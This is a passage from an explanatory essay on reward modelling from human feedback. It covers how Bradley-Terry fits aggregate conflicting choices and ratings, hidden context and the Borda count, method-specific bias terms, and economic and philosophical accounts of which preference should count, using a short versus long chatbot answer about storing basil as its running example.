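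The joint fit used by Baur and colleagues doesn't remove this dependence. It spares developers from setting a weight for each kind of feedback by hand, which helps when all the feedback reflects one reward. But every judgment still contributes a factor to the calculation, so if two methods conflict and the model has no term for the conflict, the one with more judgments or less assumed noise will tend to have more influence on the learned reward.

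Recent work is more careful about what a fitted reward represents. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the reward reflects whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using "on the sampled distribution", and training can change which responses people compare next. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that a Bradley-Terry reward produced them. It examines what reward a given set of comparisons leads to and when the Bradley-Terry formula can represent those comparisons.

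### Hidden context and the Borda count

The mix of methods is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Other examples are the annotator's identity, mood and instructions. The paper proves that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons that cover every pair equally often.

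The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, in one context, which supplies 60% of judgments, and B, C, A in another, which supplies the other 40%. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted reward puts B first, although most judgments rank A above each alternative.

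Changing which pairs people see can reverse this order. If the developer leaves out C, A comes first. A also comes first if C stays in but people see A and B together more than twice as often as either of the other pairs. If they see A and B together exactly twice as often, A and B tie. The order changes even though people's judgments stay the same, however large the datasets are.

Hidden context can also make comparisons and ratings conflict, even when people report their values perfectly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Comparisons would favour leaving the grant out by 80% to 20%. But mentioning it adds an average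 of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so a regression on accurate ratings would favour including it.

Part of any gap between models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons may therefore come from how the two formulas combine different people's answers. Ratings have an advantage only if they record how much people care. If a student needs the grant to afford college, a five-point scale doesn't let her show that it matters ten times as much to her as an annoyance does to someone else. Counting how strongly people feel also gives more influence to those with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

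The conflict disappears if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, as ordinary noise might. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without this condition, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited data on every pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on real judgments. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Pooling has the same effect on a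 reward model when two forms of one question conflict, although the annotators here had answered two different questions, so their disagreement is not a failure of procedure invariance.

### Rewards with terms for each method

Developers can easily record the elicitation method, unlike an annotator's mood, so they can replace the single reward with r(x) + b(x, m), where r is the shared reward of answer x and b is what method m adds to it. For example, b might add 0.3 for every hundred words when people rate answers. Such a term would fit Baur and colleagues' framework, which requires only a formula for how likely each answer is under a given reward.

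Statisticians add similar terms to models of sports results. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) includes features of each match, such as which team is at home. In its simulations, a model with all the relevant features fitted better than one that left a feature out. Home advantage is fairly easy to estimate because the same teams play both at home and away. Developers would likewise need people to judge many of the same answers by each method. Otherwise, developers might mistake a difference between the answers for an effect of the method.

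Sports statisticians also have an easier question, because they rarely care whether a team's true strength is its strength at home, away or on neutral ground. Data from both methods can show that ratings reward length more than choices do, by 0.3 per hundred words. To decide whether ratings overvalue length or choices undervalue it, developers must assume that one method is unbiased or specify how the biases balance. They could also measure the biases on tasks with a known reward, like the delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their participants, but they would then have to assume that people make the same errors when judging chatbot answers.

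Dandekar and colleagues add a different kind of term, for what the annotator believes about the system she is judging. Someone who compares a short road along a cliff with a longer, safer one may prefer the short road because she expects the car to drive perfectly. If the trained car drives badly, following her preference could send it over the edge. Including her belief in the formula keeps her mistaken expectation from being treated as a willingness to take risks, but it requires evidence of what she believed, because an annotator who accepts the risk and one who overestimates the car can give the same answers.

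### Distributions over rewards

When the source of the disagreement is unknown, a reward model can give each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a mean and a variance for each answer's score, using the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to AI models' choices between outcomes. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

The ranges show that information is missing from the data. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the mean-and-variance version on helpfulness judgments alone, differences between the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness judgments alone, and 53% when the model was trained on both without information about which question each annotator had answered.

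Developers still have to decide how to use the ranges. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used average scores, the version with a fixed set of scores preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, worse than the ordinary model's 25.1%. When they scored each response by nearly the worst value in its range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from this cautious scoring rule, not from the ranges. Applied to choices and ratings, the rule would favour answers that do reasonably well by both methods. That may be sensible, but an answer that scores badly by one method would be rejected however well it scores by the other.

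This approach needs no record of the method, but it makes assumptions about the shape of the ranges. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread. The mean-and-variance version also treats the two answers' scores as independent, although someone who likes long answers will probably score both higher if both are long.

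These ranges differ from the uncertainty that Baur and colleagues estimate, which concerns a single true reward and shrinks as data accumulate. If two methods conflict and the model has no bias terms, that uncertainty could become very small around a compromise that neither method's data support. A range that represents disagreement should stay wide however much data the developer collects.

### Pairwise models without a score

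A developer can also drop scores and train a pairwise model, which directly predicts how often one answer beats another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and there are no annotator effects. A pairwise model can drop the first three. For example, it could predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

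This freedom makes the model harder to train. Sixty-four answers to a prompt need only 64 scores but form 2,016 pairs, and without scores, the results for some pairs are less useful for predicting the others. The developer also needs a rule for choosing an answer when none beats all the rest. One such rule picks A, B and C a third of the time each, and no single answer beats this mix more than half of the time. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano keeps scores, but its reward model reads two responses together before scoring each one.

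Dropping the score does not by itself resolve a conflict between methods. A pairwise model trained on equal numbers of choices and price comparisons from the experiment by Tversky and colleagues would predict that people favour the safer bet 54% of the time, which is wrong for both methods. If the model's input also includes the method, the model can predict 74% for choices and 34% for prices. Those predictions match people's answers, but they do not determine which bet a system should pick for someone.

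## Which answer should count when methods disagree

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler measured how much students valued a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first, then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the difference in framing is no good reason to value the mug twice as highly, but add that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

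Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, so they need to decide which preferences count when these depend on the question. A developer could face the same problem with the two basil answers. Suppose the annotators consistently choose the short answer, A, but rate the long one, B, higher, over many repetitions and with both answers in view. The disagreement then can't be explained by noise or by annotators seeing only one answer at a time.

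Facts sometimes settle such a conflict. Energy companies sell identical gas and electricity at different prices, and customers often don't pick the cheapest supplier. Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to call this a mistake, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Likewise, if B's advice made basil rot, the developer could disregard the ratings. But both answers give the same correct advice and differ only in how much they add to it.

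### A settled preference that good conditions reveal

Charles Plott, who had once set out with Grether to discredit preference reversals, later argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have coherent preferences but need practice to discover them. Under this discovered preference hypothesis, biases can affect people's answers in an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and a reason to care, people make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

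Some evidence supports this. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which Chu and Chu made people lose money whenever their prices contradicted their choices. The participants soon became consistent and stayed consistent when given new bets. In a later study, the effect carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered their prices for the long shots, as they would if their choices had been right from the start. But they may have learned to avoid contradicting themselves without learning anything about what they wanted.

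Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited inconsistent traders. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not fade in the same way. One possible reason is that traders lose money on only some of their errors. Suppose a bidder values something at $5 but bids $8. If the market price is $6, she overpays and has a reason to bid less next time, but if it is $4, she gets a bargain and learns nothing from her mistake. Traders also tend to move their bids towards earlier market prices, even when those prices contain no useful information, so stable prices don't prove that traders have discovered their own preferences.

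Annotators get less feedback than bidders because those who give B four out of five don't have to use it on their own wilting basil. A developer who accepts Plott's hypothesis should let annotators use the answers before judging them, then see whether their choices and ratings converge. If they converge on A, the developer should train on that preference. Otherwise, the hypothesis gives no reason to trust one method over the other.

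Other economists try to infer the settled preference without waiting for experience, an approach Infante and colleagues call preference purification. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose a statistical version for a doctor whose unconscious patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's biases, then removes them before choosing a treatment. A developer who subtracts a bias term from a reward does much the same.

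Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a flawless reasoner inside each person with consistent preferences that ordinary psychology distorts. Their example is Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better, he still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by acting on it. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave his choice just as dependent on the display. Someone could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, but then SuperReasoner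 would have to invent a ranking, and it would make little sense to say that Joe already had it.

*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) includes emails in which Kahneman defended a weaker position. He had criticised Plott for treating rational behaviour as if it needed no psychological explanation, but he thought that people who give conflicting answers can sometimes say which one better expresses their "true self". He described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying after considering the lost cash, while those who considered the cash first kept their answer. Kahneman inferred that people trusted their answer about the cash more.

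These were informal observations, and Kahneman accepted that some conflicts leave people unable to say which answer is theirs, such as when they choose differently depending on whether a problem describes lives saved or lives lost. Sugden doubted that people think in terms of a true self as often as Kahneman supposed, or that they would identify the same true self in every context.

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers another defence. He suggests that a purified preference is what someone would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, which doesn't require a flawless reasoner in her head. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. Given these attitudes, it is reasonable to say she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. According to Beck, Infante and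 colleagues replied in *On the Econ within* that even this example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent. That seems too strong, since the woman herself would probably agree that the binges are a mistake. But the defence works only when a person's other attitudes favour one side, and Joe's may not.

Both defences suggest a practical test, in which the developer could show annotators their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Half of them should see their choice first and half their rating, in case the order affects the outcome. If most say they gave B a high mark for looking thorough but would rather read A, the choices should count rather than the ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews with gamblers suggest that some annotators would quickly revise an answer and a few would defend both. When annotators agree on which answer was the mistake, they supply the kind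 of assumption that behaviour alone cannot provide, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

### Preferences constructed by the question

Slovic begins his paper with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks research on preference reversals fits the third umpire best, because people put their preferences together from whatever reasons, starting points and shortcuts the question brings to mind, rather than looking them up on a master list. On this view, neither the choice of A nor the higher rating for B reveals a preference they held before being asked.

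In one experiment on highway safety, people considered two programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When they chose between the programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would pick it. A government could read the first result as strong public support for the more expensive program and the second as almost none. Slovic attributes the gap to the prominence effect, with lives saved counting for more when people choose than when they fill in a figure. The disagreement is hard to dismiss because neither method seems an obviously improper way to think about public spending.

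However, many judgments hardly depend on the method. Students ranked delayed payments in much the same order when they chose and when they rated, and NVIDIA's annotators mostly preferred the responses they had rated higher. If someone picks a correct answer over a false one however she is asked, it is odd to say the question created her preference. Slovic's claim is narrower than the joke suggests, because he applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The basil annotators may firmly believe that brevity and thoroughness are both good without having a settled view of how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

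If so, the developer has to help them form one. Slovic cites a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and himself that people who design surveys about the environment should work like architects, helping respondents build a judgment, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one. They recommend dividing a decision into parts and making the trade-offs explicit. Annotators could estimate how long each basil answer takes to read and how many readers would use the extra advice, then decide how much reading time that advice is worth. The developer would train on the resulting judgment, whether it favoured A or B.

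However, a developer who helps build a preference could steer it. The philosopher MacLean raised a similar concern about medicine. If a doctor's explanation partly creates a patient's preference, the doctor can't claim only to have informed her and respected her wishes, and must take care not to dominate her. Slovic replies that the process should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. This would rule out leading questions, but two careful procedures could still give brevity different weights. The developer would then have to justify choosing one without claiming that it measures the annotators' preferences more accurately.

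### The method that suits the purpose

Even if neither answer is the original, one may be a better guide to a particular decision. Sunstein (2018) discusses this for joint and separate evaluation in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*. One of his examples, repeated in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title (2018), involves two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to rate the second candidate higher when they judge each one alone, but the first higher when they compare them.

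Few voters know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for one politician to create, so comparing the candidates gives them information they lack. But comparison can also make a trivial difference look large, as in distinction bias, and people usually live with only one of the options. Which answer should count depends on whether the attribute that gains or loses weight in the comparison matters for the purpose of the decision. The 4,000 extra jobs matter to the people who would get them, even though nobody will experience both candidates in office. Comparison is therefore the better guide here, unless the conviction is a sign of how the candidate would behave once elected.

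The same test gives different results for different buyers of Hsee's dictionaries. A translator who often looks up rare words would benefit from the 10,000 extra entries even if she never saw the smaller dictionary, so she should trust the comparison, which favours the larger dictionary despite its torn cover. Someone who only checks the spelling of common words would rarely need the extra entries but would see the torn cover every time, so judging each dictionary alone gives him the better answer.

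When methods disagree, the developer should use the one that emphasises what matters to the user. A cook with wilting basil spends time reading B's four extra paragraphs whether or not she knows that two sentences would have been enough. If annotators choose A because they notice the extra reading time, the developer should use their choices rather than ratings of single answers, even though chatbot users usually see only one answer. If the cook had asked for everything she could do with a large harvest of basil, she would want the extra advice, and the ratings would be the better guide. This test also works when every method shows annotators both answers, because it depends on which attribute each method emphasises.

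The difficulty is that the developer must already know what is good for users, which the annotators were supposed to reveal. A company that wanted people to spend more time with its chatbot could decide that B serves its purpose better. One safeguard is to state the purpose in advance and check it against results. For example, the developer could give users A or B at random and find out whose basil lasts longer and who has to ask again.

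Asking users whether they are satisfied would be less informative. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes another of Sunstein's examples, in which an insurer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap, basic health plan and she prefers it. She would have preferred an expensive, comprehensive plan if she had started with that one, so her satisfaction with either plan does not show that it was the better one for her.

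### Rankings that hold under every method

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to avoid deciding which answer is right. They distinguish the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the order of a list, the default option and an arbitrary number that someone has just seen. Their ranking, written P*, is roughly

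x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any acceptable condition.

If someone would pick an option from a set under some acceptable condition, the ranking P* places nothing else in the set above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property ranks fewer pairs.

P* also cannot contain a cycle. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. Someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another option. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. This argument requires knowing what she would choose from all three, so if annotators have only compared pairs, their answers can still form a cycle with no best option.

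The student who weighted prizes differently when choosing than when pricing shows how the criterion works. The safer bet was worth $7.30 to her by one method and $8.11 by the other, while the long shot was worth $4.48 or $12.61. If both methods are acceptable, she is better off with the safer bet than with $7, and better off with $13 than with the long shot. The criterion doesn't rank the two bets against each other or determine whether she should sell the long shot for $6. Bernheim and Rangel define P* for choices, so applying it to prices means treating a higher price as if it were a choice, and a developer would have to treat a higher rating the same way.

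An obvious objection to P* is that it gives no guidance where people want it. It leaves A and B unranked and could do the same for many other pairs. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, comparisons and ratings gave the same winner for only 27% of pairs. P* would rank just those, because a tie means that the annotators would accept either answer. A looser version also ranks x above y when one method favours x and the other gives a tie. That would cover 72% of pairs, but it can produce cycles, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. These percentages are only illustrative, since the judgments were noisy and different people provided the ratings and the comparisons.

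Bernheim and Rangel reply that a planner can exclude conditions that confuse or manipulate people, which leaves fewer conflicts. If annotators had rushed their ratings, for example, the developer could drop the ratings and rank A first. But deciding what to exclude can reopen the original dispute. Suppose a woman chooses one thing in advance and another at the time. Some people trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, and others trust the later one because she didn't fully appreciate the reward until then. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices can't settle which one to trust. Their approach has the advantage of requiring anyone who wants to exclude an answer to give a reason.

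A developer who accepted both methods would train only on pairs where they agree. Leaving out the other pairs would not be neutral, though, because the chatbot would still have to answer the question about basil. If A and B received equal rewards, their relative chances would stay as they were in the starting model. The reward model might also score one higher because of what it had learned from other pairs. The developer could instead let the user decide, by having the chatbot give the short answer and offer to say more.

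A developer who still needs a single ranking could use regularisation, which Infante and colleagues suggest as a modest alternative to purification. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming that it is the person's true home. A developer could likewise combine choices and ratings by a fixed rule without claiming that the result is the annotators' true preference. Beck objects that data adjusted to suit a planner's model are poor evidence of what is good for people. That is a good reason not to present the resulting reward as what the annotators want, but the rule could still be useful for building a product.

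### Reasons and agreed standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference ranks one option above another without recording why. An annotator might choose A because it is short or because she distrusts advice about freezing herbs, and these reasons lead to different verdicts on the next pair. A developer needs to know people's reasons to predict which judgments they would endorse in new cases.

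Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by separate values, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing depends on context and can fail. For example, someone choosing between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country with no political freedom may be unable to say which is better, even though she doesn't consider them equally good.

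On this view, the basil annotators may consider A more direct and B more thorough whichever way they answer, and change only how they weigh the two qualities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. People might agree, for instance, that an assistant should solve a practical problem first and offer background only if the user wants it. By that standard A is better, and the annotators would have rated B higher only because they were applying a different standard. A service that gives medical information might need a standard that requires more detail.

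People still have to choose the standard and judge whether an answer meets it, so the way they are asked matters here too. In the trolley experiments, comparing two cases seemed to push people towards principles that are easy to state, and a meeting about standards could have the same effect. People's stated reasons can also be unreliable. Wu's participants often defended an answer they had just rejected.

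But people can question a written standard and propose exceptions to it, which they can't do with an unexplained mark out of five. With narrower questions, a change of method is also less likely to alter how people weigh one value against another. Some effects remain, though. Hsee's students could not judge even a single attribute, a CD changer's distortion rating, on its own. A developer could test each part of the standard by asking about it in several ways. If annotators agree about directness and thoroughness whichever method is used but still rank A and B differently overall, the remaining question is how much detail an assistant should give unasked, which the developer can put openly to the people who will use the chatbot.
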